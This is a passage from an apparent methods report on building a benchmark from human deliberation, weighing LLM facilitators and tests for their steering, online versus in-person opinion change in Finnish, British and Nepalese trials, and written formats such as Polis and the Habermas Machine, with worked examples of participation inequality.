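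A facilitator that proposes no verdicts should have a weaker effect than this. The shifts in the charity experiment seem to have come mostly from participants' own proposals. None of these experiments shows a facilitator drawing groups towards its own opinions.

The devil's-advocate messages are a bigger risk. Córdova and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to identify the emerging consensus, pick a rival option and give strong reasons for it. On a value item, it would argue against whichever side was winning. This could push verdicts towards an even split whatever the model's own leanings, and participants would be weighing model-written arguments.

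Nudges are safer because they don't need to mention either side's arguments, and they are a likely source of the extra facts in the city experiment. A cautious benchmark could therefore allow an LLM facilitator to send nudges but not summaries or devil's-advocate messages. The facilitator would then do little more than the Stanford platform's software already does, though it might time and word the nudges better.

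### How to check for steering

The best check is to have some rooms discuss the same items with only the automated moderator. If the benchmark normally used an LLM facilitator, adding three control rooms for each of 500 items would take 3,750 participant-hours, a tenth of the running example's total. As with the test of model-written agendas, only the average across items would be informative. With 500 items, the organisers could probably detect an average shift of about two points in a direction chosen in advance.

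The organisers need to choose which direction of shift to test for, because opposite shifts cancel out in an average. In the charity experiment, whatever one charity lost the others gained, so the average shift had to be zero. The organisers could test whether verdicts move towards the answers that the facilitator's model gives when asked about the items directly. They could also test whether verdicts move away from the side that most participants favoured before the discussion, which would expose the effect of the devil's-advocate messages. To see whether the facilitator is pressing people to agree, they could compare how widely opinions vary in facilitated and control rooms. Control rooms would show whether facilitation changed the verdicts, but not whether it made them worse.

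Organisers could also use models from three different developers to facilitate the three rooms for each item, assigning people to models at random as Hewitt and colleagues did. If the verdicts varied with the model, at least one model would be influencing them. Organisers could also test whether a model scores higher against the rooms it facilitated itself. They could instead judge each model only against rooms that other developers' models had facilitated, although the verdict on each item would then come from 20 people and its standard error would rise from nine points to eleven.

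Rotating models would miss any habit that they all share, such as restating every proposal. Only the control rooms could reveal that.

Organisers could use the transcripts to help explain a shift by counting how often the facilitator repeated each argument and comparing this with how often participants raised it. They should also keep the scores for messages the system never sent, since it might influence a discussion by consistently failing to nudge people on one side. Counting is more reliable than asking reviewers whether each message was fair, because people disagree so much about what good facilitation is.

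Simulated participants are a poor substitute for people in these tests, though they would make all of them much cheaper. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* cites studies in which groups of language models behaved differently from human groups and failed to reproduce how conflict develops.

### Using the model before the discussion

Instead of joining the discussion, a model can prepare people for it individually. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans, who discussed contested policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes chatting with Google's Gemma 4, which was instructed to stay neutral and help them examine their knowledge and assumptions. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

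The discussions were about a third of a standard deviation better after the chat than after the video, and the advantage over the writing exercise was nearly as large. The improvement was largest in groups that disagreed, the groups a benchmark needs most. However, Gemma 4 also rated the discussions, so it was judging the effects of its own chats. Li and colleagues checked its ratings against those of another Google model and had people check a sample of 108 messages.

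The model can still influence the verdicts with this method. People who chatted with Gemma 4 changed their opinions during the chat, while those in the other two conditions changed theirs during the group discussion. A benchmark that used such chats would have to record opinions before the chat, after the chat and after the discussion to see how much of each verdict came from talking to other people.

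## Opinion change online and in person

Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll with people who travelled to one place, talked for a weekend and ate together. A benchmark that moves the discussion online usually removes the human moderator too. If either change affects what people conclude, evidence from in-person polls may not apply to the benchmark's verdicts.

Researchers have long worried that deliberation might work differently online than in person. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Shanto Iyengar compared online and face-to-face Deliberative Polls on American foreign policy in 2004, and Kimmo Grönlund, Kim Strandberg and Staffan Himmelroos made a similar comparison in Finland in 2009. The developers of the Stanford platform later found that its users were about as satisfied as participants in an in-person poll on a comparable topic. But these were two separate events, so differences in the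 people or topics could have hidden an effect of the setting. Randomly assigning participants to deliberate online or in person avoids this problem.

### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

The most informative experiment was a Deliberative Poll called the Citizens' Parliament, held in Finland in November 2023 and described in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024). The organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns. Of the 2,333 who volunteered, 671 took part, and each received €200 for the weekend. The organisers selected participants to resemble the population in gender, age, education, language and electoral district.

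The participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that Finland's parliament considers if they gather 50,000 signatures. One would allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, and another would legalise cannabis for adults. The third would adjust fuel tax to keep prices reasonable, and the fourth would abolish a tax on diesel vehicles.

The organisers assigned participants by lot to one of three settings. Two hundred people met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators. Another 234 met on Zoom with the same moderators, and 237 used the Stanford platform with its automated moderator. All three settings otherwise followed the usual Deliberative Poll procedure, with groups of about ten. Participants rated their agreement with each initiative from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions.

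Across all 671 people, average support for the drug rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2, and for legalising cannabis from 4.1 to 5.3. Support for the fuel initiative fell from 7.3 to 6.1, and for the diesel initiative from 6.1 to 4.9. All four changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The organisers concluded that the setting had made little difference. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, quotes Grönlund as saying that it "does not seem to significantly impact the development of opinions". Gelauff and colleagues also describe the shifts as similar. But the averages for each setting, which Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, presented while the team was still analysing the data, look less alike:

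| Initiative | Hotel, human moderator | Zoom, human moderator | Platform, automated moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow drug rooms | 5.7 to 6.7 (+1.0) | 5.4 to 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.5 to 6.2 (+0.7) |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 to 5.6 (+1.5) | 4.0 to 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 to 5.4 (+1.3) |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.0 to 5.2 (−1.8) | 7.3 to 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.5 to 7.1 (−0.4) |
| Abolish the diesel tax | 6.0 to 4.2 (−1.8) | 6.2 to 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.2 to 5.5 (−0.7) |

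Opinion moved in the same direction in all three settings, which is good evidence that deliberating online does not lead people to entirely different views. But the average shift per initiative was larger in the hotel, at 1.5 points, than on Zoom (1.0) or the platform (0.8).

The same moderators worked in the hotel and on Zoom, so comparing those two settings shows roughly how moving online affects opinion change. Opinions shifted less on Zoom for every initiative, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Because the same people answered all four questions, this consistency is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

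Opinions on drugs shifted slightly more on the automated platform than on Zoom with human moderators, while opinions on fuel and diesel shifted less. Jäske treats the automated groups as an exception to the fall in support for the fuel initiative. She notes that drug policy was easier to discuss and that fuel taxation was technical. Perhaps a human moderator helps most when a group doesn't understand its topic well, but the experiment can't establish this, because the platform's speaking queue and timed turns could also have caused the difference.

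Differences in learning do not explain why people in the hotel changed their opinions most. All participants answered eight factual questions before and after the event. The share of correct answers rose from 30% to 54% in the hotel, from 32% to 58% on Zoom and from 31% to 51% on the platform. The Zoom groups learned at least as much as the hotel groups but changed their opinions less.

### Trials in Britain and Nepal

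The British innovation foundation Nesta ran a similar comparison in 2025, described in *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*. Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, half of them online and half in Newcastle, Birmingham or London. All the workshops lasted three and a half hours and followed the same plan. The same core team of facilitators ran both kinds, so the trial tests the effect of meeting online but not of automated moderation.

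Nesta measured five attitudes, including trust in public-sector AI and feeling able to influence decisions about it. These rose by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between online and in-person workshops. Participants rated the quality of the discussion at 4.76 out of 5 on average, which Nesta acknowledges left little room for a difference to appear. Only enjoyment differed significantly (p = .007), at 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online.

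Nesta has an interest in showing that the online version works, because all the workshops used its own platform, Zeitgeist, and it offers to design deliberations for clients. It does warn that the results may not hold for Zoom, Teams or other suppliers' platforms.

In May 2025, Mirko Reul and colleagues tested the Stanford platform under harder conditions, with weak internet connections, in a randomized trial on agricultural policy in Nepal. Some participants used the platform without video. It assigned 268 people to rooms for a 1.5-hour session, and they stayed for an average of 1.2 hours, so the connections held up well enough for most of the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there, but they give no effect sizes, and Gelauff also helped write the Nepalese report. The rooms ended with a different kind of group task than in Finland, so the trial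 did not test quite the same procedure. Both studies are still in peer review.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test assesses whether a gap is too large to attribute to chance. If it isn't, the settings may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A confidence interval helps distinguish these cases because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data.

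Support for the Finnish drug rooms rose by 1.0 point in the hotel and 0.5 on Zoom. Neither Grönlund and colleagues nor Jäske give the spread of individual changes, but if the standard deviation was 2.5 points and group members influenced each other a little, the 95% confidence interval for the half-point gap would run from about −0.1 to 1.1. The gap would not be significant, because the interval includes zero. But the true gap could also be as large as 1.1. In that case, if Zoom moved people by 0.5, the hotel would have moved them by 1.6, more than three times as far.

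Under the same assumptions, the gap of 1.4 points between the hotel and the platform on fuel prices has an interval of about 0.8 to 2.0. It would still be significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons in the table. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, a later conference abstract by Herne and Grönlund, mentions "slight differences" in the degree of change but concludes that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. They had the individual answers, which are better evidence than an assumed spread, but "slight" still doesn't describe the fuel result well.

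Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had expected this conclusion. Their earlier abstract on the experiment, *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, lists among its hypotheses that opinion changes would not differ between the three settings. If researchers take a non-significant result to confirm such a hypothesis, a small, noisy experiment is more likely to confirm it than a large, careful one.

An equivalence test removes that perverse advantage. Researchers first choose the largest gap they would ignore, say half a point, and then claim the settings are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval, by convention a 90% interval, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With the same assumed spread, a study of two truly identical settings would need about 430 people in each for an 80% chance of passing, or about 620 after allowing for influence within groups. The Finnish experiment had 200 to 237 per setting.

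Nesta also argues that because its trial could detect the half-point gap in enjoyment, any gap it missed in the other outcomes is probably smaller. But enjoyment was measured on a ten-point scale and attitudes on a five-point scale, where half a point is more than the entire shift of 0.39. Even a gap equal to the same share of the attitude scale would be about 0.2 points. With a gap that size, online workshops could have shifted attitudes by 0.3 points and in-person ones by 0.5, a difference a commissioner might well care about.

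A small gap between online and in-person opinion change matters more to a benchmark than to a single poll because it could affect thousands of verdicts. If people change their minds less online, their verdicts will stay closer to quick survey answers, and the benchmark will favour models that match those answers.

### Equal averages, different verdicts

The Finnish figures also show how an average over several questions can mislead. The signed shifts on the four initiatives average −0.28 both in the hotel and on Zoom, although opinion moved further in the hotel on every initiative. The differences between the settings cancel because two initiatives gained support and two lost it.

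Nesta's figure of 0.39 is also an average. It combines attitudes as different as knowledge of public-sector AI and trust in it, so people could have learned more but gained less trust online than in person without changing the average, whereas a benchmark needs each answer separately.

Before deliberation, average support for abolishing the diesel tax was between 6.0 and 6.2 in all three settings, above the midpoint of 5.0. Afterwards it was 4.2 in the hotel groups, 5.0 in the Zoom groups and 5.5 in the platform groups. A benchmark that recorded only whether the average was above or below the midpoint would therefore show the hotel groups against abolition and the platform groups in favour.

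Groups with the same average on an item can still hold different opinions. An average of 5.0 could come from a group in which everyone is undecided or from one split evenly between 0 and 10. Herne and Grönlund report that opinions depolarised in all three settings, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the change in each. A comparison for a benchmark should therefore cover the spread of answers to each item as well as the average.

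Organisers could check their benchmark by having in-person groups discuss a sample of its items. As in the test for steering by a facilitator, they would have to choose a direction in advance. Based on the Finnish results, they could test whether in-person groups move further than online groups in the direction that the two combined moved. Using 100 items with three in-person rooms each would add 750 participant-hours and could probably detect an average gap of about a third of a point.

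### What automated rooms do compared with no discussion

The trials described so far compare one kind of discussion with another, but a 2021 American poll on climate and energy compared automated rooms on the Stanford platform with no discussion. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, analyses 962 people who deliberated in 104 small groups and 661 who only answered the questionnaires. The research organisation NORC drew both samples from the same national panel. The comparison group matters because opinions on climate can change with the news, even without discussion.

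Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more willing to include new nuclear plants in the energy mix. But most Republicans still resisted a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

Fishkin and colleagues then looked at the 27 questions on which the parties were furthest apart. On 22 of them, opinions changed significantly more among the participants than in the comparison group. Opinion in the comparison group as a whole barely changed.

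A year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked both groups which party should control Congress and how much various issues mattered to their vote. Participants who cared more about climate were more likely to want Democratic control, whereas concern about climate was hardly related to party preference in the comparison group. Among people who rated climate as most important, participants were 10% more likely than the comparison group to favour the Democrats, while among those who rated it unimportant they were 23% less likely. The researchers repeated the analysis for crime, which nobody had discussed, and found no such difference.

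This is evidence that a few hours in automated rooms can still have an effect a year later, but it is less clear how. Fishkin and colleagues tested whether deliberation had worked by changing people's worry, beliefs and knowledge about the climate. They found evidence of this for the importance of climate as a voting issue, but mostly not for a preference for either party. The voting analysis also doesn't show whether people kept their new opinions on the 72 questions, which anyone building a benchmark would want to know before publishing those opinions.

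The poll also can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing materials and expert panels, since the comparison group had none of them. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues come closer to doing so in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. In 2017, they recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration. Some discussed it in online groups, and others worked through a questionnaire alone, with the same videos and trade-offs. A third group only had access to the information. Across dozens of questions about satisfaction, learning, feelings and civic attitudes, the overall effect of group discussion was almost double that of thinking alone. Discussing an issue online seems to add something to reading about it online, at least on these measures.

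A benchmark could get its comparison group with little extra effort. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Norwegian study by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (2024) in which two groups discussed different topics and each served as the comparison for the other. In the running example, people in one room could also answer a few items that only other rooms discussed. Changes in those answers would show how much opinion shifts when people haven't discussed the items.

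### Satisfaction, informal contact and dropout

Finnish participants were most satisfied when they met in person. Grönlund and colleagues report that 95% of the hotel groups were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% of the human-moderated Zoom groups and 83% of those on the automated platform. The hotel groups had a larger lead in the share who were very satisfied, at 70%, compared with 46% on Zoom and 39% on the automated platform.

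The ratings of the discussions themselves matter more for verdicts, because a group cannot consider an unpopular argument that someone holds back. Jäske reports that people on the automated platform were the least likely to feel heard or to dare to say what they really thought. They also gave the lowest ratings for even-handed moderation and for how well others explained their opinions, though the ratings were still high overall.

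Fishkin and colleagues report more favorable results, with participants rating the platform at least as highly as people rate projects with human moderators. But they compare ratings across separate projects. The Finnish comparison is the better guide because it used random assignment.

Part of the gap may come from what happens between sessions. People in the Finnish hotel ate together and could stay the night, and Gelauff and colleagues say they have been unable to reproduce the camaraderie of shared meals and coffee breaks online. People who have had lunch with someone they disagree with may listen more carefully in the afternoon. This could explain why the hotel groups changed their opinions more without learning more.

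It is hard to say whether the extra opinion change in person is an improvement. Informal contact could make people more open to good arguments, or more reluctant to disagree with someone they like. It also lets people in different groups influence each other, for example over dinner. The running example uses three rooms per item partly because three separate discussions give more information than one, and rooms are easier to keep separate online.

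Dropout can also affect the measured shifts. The American climate poll assigned 1,262 people to rooms, according to the platform's records, but Fishkin and colleagues analysed 962. The records may count some people twice, for example if they switched devices. If the other 300 were all separate people and none changed their minds, the average shift would be about a quarter smaller among everyone assigned than among those analysed. The Finnish platform groups lost a smaller share, with 237 of the 266 people assigned included in the results, and Jäske says that few participants dropped out of the event as a whole.

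Which participants stay can affect the result as much as how many stay. In Finland, people aged 18 to 34 made up 39% of the participants but only 24% of the population, while those over 64 made up 17% instead of 28.5%. Older participants still favoured abolishing the diesel tax much more than younger ones did. Weighting each age group by its share of the population would raise average support after the discussions from 4.9 to about 5.2, back above the midpoint.

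## Asynchronous deliberation and unequal participation

People in an online room all have to be there at the same time, and they usually speak one by one. In the running example, this leaves each of ten people less than a minute and a half per item. In a written discussion, all ten can write at once. If the discussion is also asynchronous, they can write whenever it suits them, so nobody loses a turn if their connection drops.

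But people who write alone can also ignore each other. In a room, someone who gives a bad reason may hear right away what is wrong with it. The main written formats differ in how much of this feedback they keep.

### Threaded forums

In a threaded forum, people reply beneath each other's messages, and the replies branch into a tree. Perrault and Zhang (2019), in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation*, describe one they ran in Singapore. They surveyed 2,006 citizens about population policy, and 510 of them went on to discuss it for three weeks, with a week each for fertility, foreign workers and the integration of new citizens. Before each topic, participants had to go through slides of facts and figures. They then posted under numerical IDs. Each week ended with a poll, which the moderators wrote after reading the posts. After the three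 weeks, participants answered the survey questions again.

People can argue back and forth on a forum for days, but nobody has to reply, and a good objection can go unread. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021), a review of 85 publications on mass online deliberation, notes that when a forum sorts posts by time instead of topic, people struggle to connect the posts and often repeat what others have said.

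A moderator could point people to unanswered objections, but Shortall and colleagues cite an estimate of one human moderator for every 20 users, so the 15,500 people in the running example would need 775 moderators. Participants may also respond badly to more moderation. In Singapore, moderators of the heavily moderated groups also arranged selected posts into a map of the discussion. Participants in those groups thought other people's claims were less valid and the policy less legitimate than participants in the lightly moderated groups did.

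### Polis

Polis does not let participants reply to each other. They submit short statements on a topic, moderators decide which ones to include, and everyone votes agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software then clusters people with similar voting patterns into opinion groups.

Suppose four people vote on three statements about ride-hailing. Ana and Ben agree that drivers need a taxi licence and disagree that the market should set fares, while Chen and Dita vote the opposite way. All four agree that drivers need insurance. Polis would put Ana and Ben in one group and Chen and Dita in another, and the organisers would see that insurance has support in both. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses published votes from conversations including a real Taiwanese one on ride-hailing, in which Polis had sorted the voters into two groups.

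Participants here don't respond to each other's reasons. Someone who disagrees with a statement can submit a rival one, but the people who voted on the original may never see it. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested what people miss when they see only the level of support for a proposal. In the study, 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, and tried to win as much predicted support as possible from people the researchers had interviewed. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only how support was distributed. Those who heard the reasons wrote proposals that acknowledged more viewpoints, and said they understood other people's perspectives better. The study is small, and the second result is self-reported.

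A Polis vote is therefore closer to a survey answer than to a deliberated verdict. Polis votes also skew toward agreement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations and finds that 81.7% of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. If a benchmark turned such statements into items, a model that agreed with everything would match the majority on about four items in five.

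### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system in which a language model writes for the group. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group, usually of five, uses it to discuss a question:

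1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion. The software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election.
4. The participants rank the best drafts themselves, which produces a winner.
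5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
6. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants might consider whether a chatbot should tell parents that their child has mentioned self-harm. One writes that a life matters more than privacy, and another that teenagers will stop asking for help if it does. The draft statement might be that the chatbot should alert parents only when the danger is immediate. A participant might ask in a critique who decides what counts as immediate, and the revised statement would have to address that.

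Participants in this format respond to reasons only after a model has merged and reworded them. Nobody sees who gave a reason or has to reply to that person. Mediators call this caucus mediation, because the mediator meets each party separately.

In the experiments, people wrote alone but at the same time, in sessions that covered three questions in about an hour. The steps could be spread over several days, but the experiments do not show whether the results would be the same. The format also takes more of participants' time, since at three items an hour the running example would need 50,000 participant-hours instead of 37,500. Each person gets five minutes just to write an opinion, more than three times the speaking time in a room of ten. However, the average opinion was only 65 words long, which takes about half a minute to say.

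### What the Habermas Machine changed

Tessler and colleagues first compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one participant received some training and the promise of a bonus, then wrote statements for the other five. The others preferred the system's statement to the human's 56% of the time. These mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a skilled mediator.

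The change in opinions matters more to a benchmark. Tessler and colleagues measured "group agreement", the gap between the share of a group that supports a position and the share that opposes it. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the Habermas Machine, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds and keeping the same view in 60.3%.

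Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement within their groups did not change. This is good evidence that reading other people's views was not what brought the mediated groups together. It also raises doubt that voting on statements in Polis would change many minds, although Polis users see far more statements.

In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority grew 20% to 26% of the time, so the system did not simply help the majority win. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. In an analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so writing critiques evidently increased their influence.

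Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

When separate groups move in the same direction, the model may be pushing them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved more towards a position when the model's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). But they measured only which side a statement favoured, so a model that gave both sides equal weight but consistently chose better arguments for one side would pass.

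Another objection is to the aim of training the system to write statements that people will endorse. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer deliberation towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think it is fair. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it means that endorsing one doesn't necessarily show which position a person holds. A benchmark would do better to use the positions that participants give privately before and after the discussion, and keep the statement as a record of the reasons.

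*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper by the same team with no new experiment, asks how the system could serve much larger groups. Giving it a thousand opinions at once could produce bland statements, and people would struggle to check whether it had made up some of the opinions it summarised. The paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, but nobody knows yet whether they would still recognise their views in the last one. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with better software, participants still have to read, write and come back.

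### Live discussion against written discussion

A benchmark's organisers would want to know whether people reach different verdicts when they write to each other over several days instead of talking. The direct test is to assign people at random to one format or the other and give both groups the same items, but neither of the following studies provides it. The PICOLA project compared live online deliberation with face-to-face deliberation and explored asynchronous deliberation in a second phase, but according to Perrault and Zhang, its deliberation results were never formally published. *Designing for democracy?* (Strandberg, 2014) used a 70-person experiment to compare online discussion designed on deliberative principles with discussion left to run itself. The designed version generally did better, but the experiment did not test timing, and participants answered questions only afterwards,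 so it could not measure how far their views had moved.

Indirect evidence suggests that live groups converge less consistently than the Habermas Machine's groups did. *Beyond Polarization* compares people who deliberated in the 32-country forum with a randomly chosen control group that only answered the survey twice. The spread of opinion among the deliberators narrowed on 43 of the 71 questions and widened on 28. In the control group, it widened on only two. If this difference is real, a benchmark built with the Habermas Machine would show less disagreement than one built from live groups. But the comparison is weak because the studies used different topics and different measures of disagreement.

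*Beyond Polarization* also measures how much people's ranking from most opposed to most in favour changed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first. The median τ was 0.296 in the control group and 0.248 among the deliberators. This means that two people picked at random kept the same order about 65% of the time without deliberation and 62% of the time with it. τ was lower among the deliberators on 69 of the 71 questions, but most of the reshuffling happened without any discussion. Any trial of written deliberation would therefore need a control group that answers twice without deliberating, or researchers would mistake this instability for changed minds.

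### How unequal participation is

Writing lets everyone contribute at once, but it doesn't make them contribute equally. The usual measure of this is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person contributes everything. To calculate it, rank the people from least to most active and multiply each person's contributions by their rank. Then:

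Gini = 2 × (sum of rank × contributions) ÷ (people × total contributions) − (people + 1) ÷ people

Suppose ten people write 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 posts about an item, for a total of 20. If they are ranked from fewest posts to most, the sum of rank times posts is 169, so the Gini coefficient is 338 ÷ 200 − 1.1 = 0.59. Another measure is the share of posts written by the most active 1% or 10% of participants. Here the top 10% is one person, who wrote 40% of the posts.

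Excluding the three silent people lowers the Gini to 0.41. Many published figures cover only people who contributed something, so they understate the inequality among everyone who could have contributed.

Large open platforms are very unequal even by that generous count. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) studies Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to posts. Among the people who wrote notes, the Gini coefficient was 0.68, and the top 1% wrote 28% of the notes. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) finds that inequality in news site comments comes mainly from a few people posting a great deal, not from the rest posting unusually little.

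Unequal participation gets worse as communities grow. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports that in small communities on the forum site Reddit, the most active 40% of users may write 60% of the comments, while in large ones 20% or fewer often do. This favours many small written groups over one big forum. The same study found accounts that posted around ten million comments a month, which no human could do. A benchmark that recruits its participants can exclude such accounts more easily than an open website can.

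Format also affects how equally the same people participate. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) looks at groups that met in person and also had an optional online forum. Among people who posted online, the amount each person contributed was more unequal in the forum (Gini 0.47) than face to face (0.35). These people differed mainly in how long their contributions were, not in how often they contributed.

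Polis spreads participation more widely by requiring less of each person. The 119 conversations contain 6,540,474 votes and 43,542 statements, or 150 votes per statement. The average participant cast 58 votes, but there was only one statement for every 2.6 participants, so at least 62% of participants wrote no statements. They could vote only on what others had chosen to raise.

Participation is also unequal in live rooms, even with a speaking queue. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed transcripts from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 Deliberative Poll of young Americans on the Stanford platform. On the first day, the 589 participants spoke for an average of 208 seconds, with a standard deviation of 203 seconds; 61 never spoke, and one spoke for almost 18 minutes. An exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, has a Gini coefficient of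 0.5, so the coefficient for speaking time may be near that.

### Talking more and persuading more

Someone can dominate a discussion in volume, by contributing more than anyone else, or in influence, by moving other people's verdicts towards their own. How much volume matters depends on how the benchmark collects its verdicts. In a Deliberative Poll, everyone answers the final survey once, so talkative people affect the result only if they persuade others. If organisers inferred the verdict from forum posts, volume would count directly. Suppose the person who wrote eight posts in the example opposes a proposal and the other six who posted support it. Opponents would then have written 40% of the posts but make up only 14% of the people who posted.

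Kim measured both kinds of dominance. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than others, and people with a degree spoke 30% and 54% longer than students working towards one. Less educated participants were more likely to say nothing on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day spoke longer than the students. But these characteristics explained only a small part of why some people talked more than others.

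Speaking more did not consistently bring more influence. Across 460 combinations of a group and a proposal, Kim checked whether the group's average opinion moved towards the initial opinion of its more advantaged members. It did so in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how she defined advantage, which is close to chance. She also tested whether people conformed to the most vocal quarter of their group. The gap between a participant's opinion and theirs had a significant effect for only two of the eight proposals, and in opposite directions. Less educated participants did conform more on a regional minimum income and a wealth tax, but not on funding for a climate corps.

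This is only partly reassuring. The participants were mostly college students, and the organisers had not sampled them at random, so differences in status were probably smaller than in a cross-section of the public.

*Beyond Polarization* uses the same event but looks at what people said instead of who said it. GPT-4o coded each statement from 0 (opposing the proposal) to 2 (supporting it), with 1 as neutral. When the average was half a point higher, the room's opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards support on the 0-to-10 survey scale. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples, but new information made no detectable difference. The link also held, a little more weakly, for people who had said nothing about the proposal (28% of the room on average), who may have listened and been persuaded. But nobody randomised what people said, and both the statements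 and the shifts could have come from reading the same briefing.

The two studies are compatible. *Beyond Polarization* averages over statements, so someone who speaks ten times counts ten times. If talkative people hold much the same range of views as everyone else, their extra talk doesn't skew what participants hear, but it could on an item where they lean one way. An organiser could check for this by averaging participants' pre-discussion opinions in two ways, once counting everyone equally and once weighting each person by speaking time. If the plain average is 5.0 and the weighted one is 6.5, participants heard mostly from supporters, and the verdict deserves less trust.

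### What the remedies cost

A cap on contributions would make participation somewhat more equal. With a limit of three posts each, the ten people in the example would write 14 posts instead of 20, and the Gini would fall from 0.59 to 0.47. It would not fall further because a cap does nothing for the three people who wrote nothing. The group would also lose some arguments. In Kim's data, speaking time had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of arguments a person gave for or against a proposal. Someone who has reached the limit also can't answer a question about an earlier post, so a cap should at least exempt such answers.

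Getting silent people to write may do more good. The Habermas Machine does this by asking everyone for an opinion and a critique. Perrault and Zhang paid each participant 50 Singapore dollars, plus up to 30 more for posting, reading and reacting. Paying by activity can get silent people to post, but it also rewards people who already post a lot. A benchmark could pay each participant only for their first post on each item.

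Another option is to send each reader a random selection of posts, so that the most active people can't fill everyone's screen. The software should pick an author at random and then one of that author's posts. If it picked from all the posts, the person who wrote eight of the 20 would still get 40% of the attention, compared with 14% when it picks the author first.

Random selection works badly when there is too much to read. In experiments based on Polis data, *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gave each voter 20 comments. That was 65% of the smallest conversation, which had 31 comments, but 1% of the largest, which had 1,719. With 1,000 voters, each comment in the largest conversation would get about 12 votes, and the estimate of its support would have a standard error of roughly 15 percentage points. Readers may also see an argument without the reply that refutes it. The software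 can prevent this by sending the two together, but that adds to the reading.

Weighting adjusts the count after the discussion, for example by counting each author once however much they posted. This corrects verdicts that organisers infer from posts, but it cannot undo persuasion that has already happened. Weights can also reflect how strongly people feel, but Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that participants may then gain by exaggerating. The Habermas Machine combines rankings instead.

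Finally, a model can summarise the discussion so that a point made once gets as much space as one made eight times. This saves more reading than any of the other remedies, but participants then respond to the model's version of an argument and can't ask the author what it meant. Tessler and colleagues point out that language models can also be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, so the Habermas Machine might pick statements that suit those people less well. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. This would help, but participants would have to check predictions as well as discuss the item.

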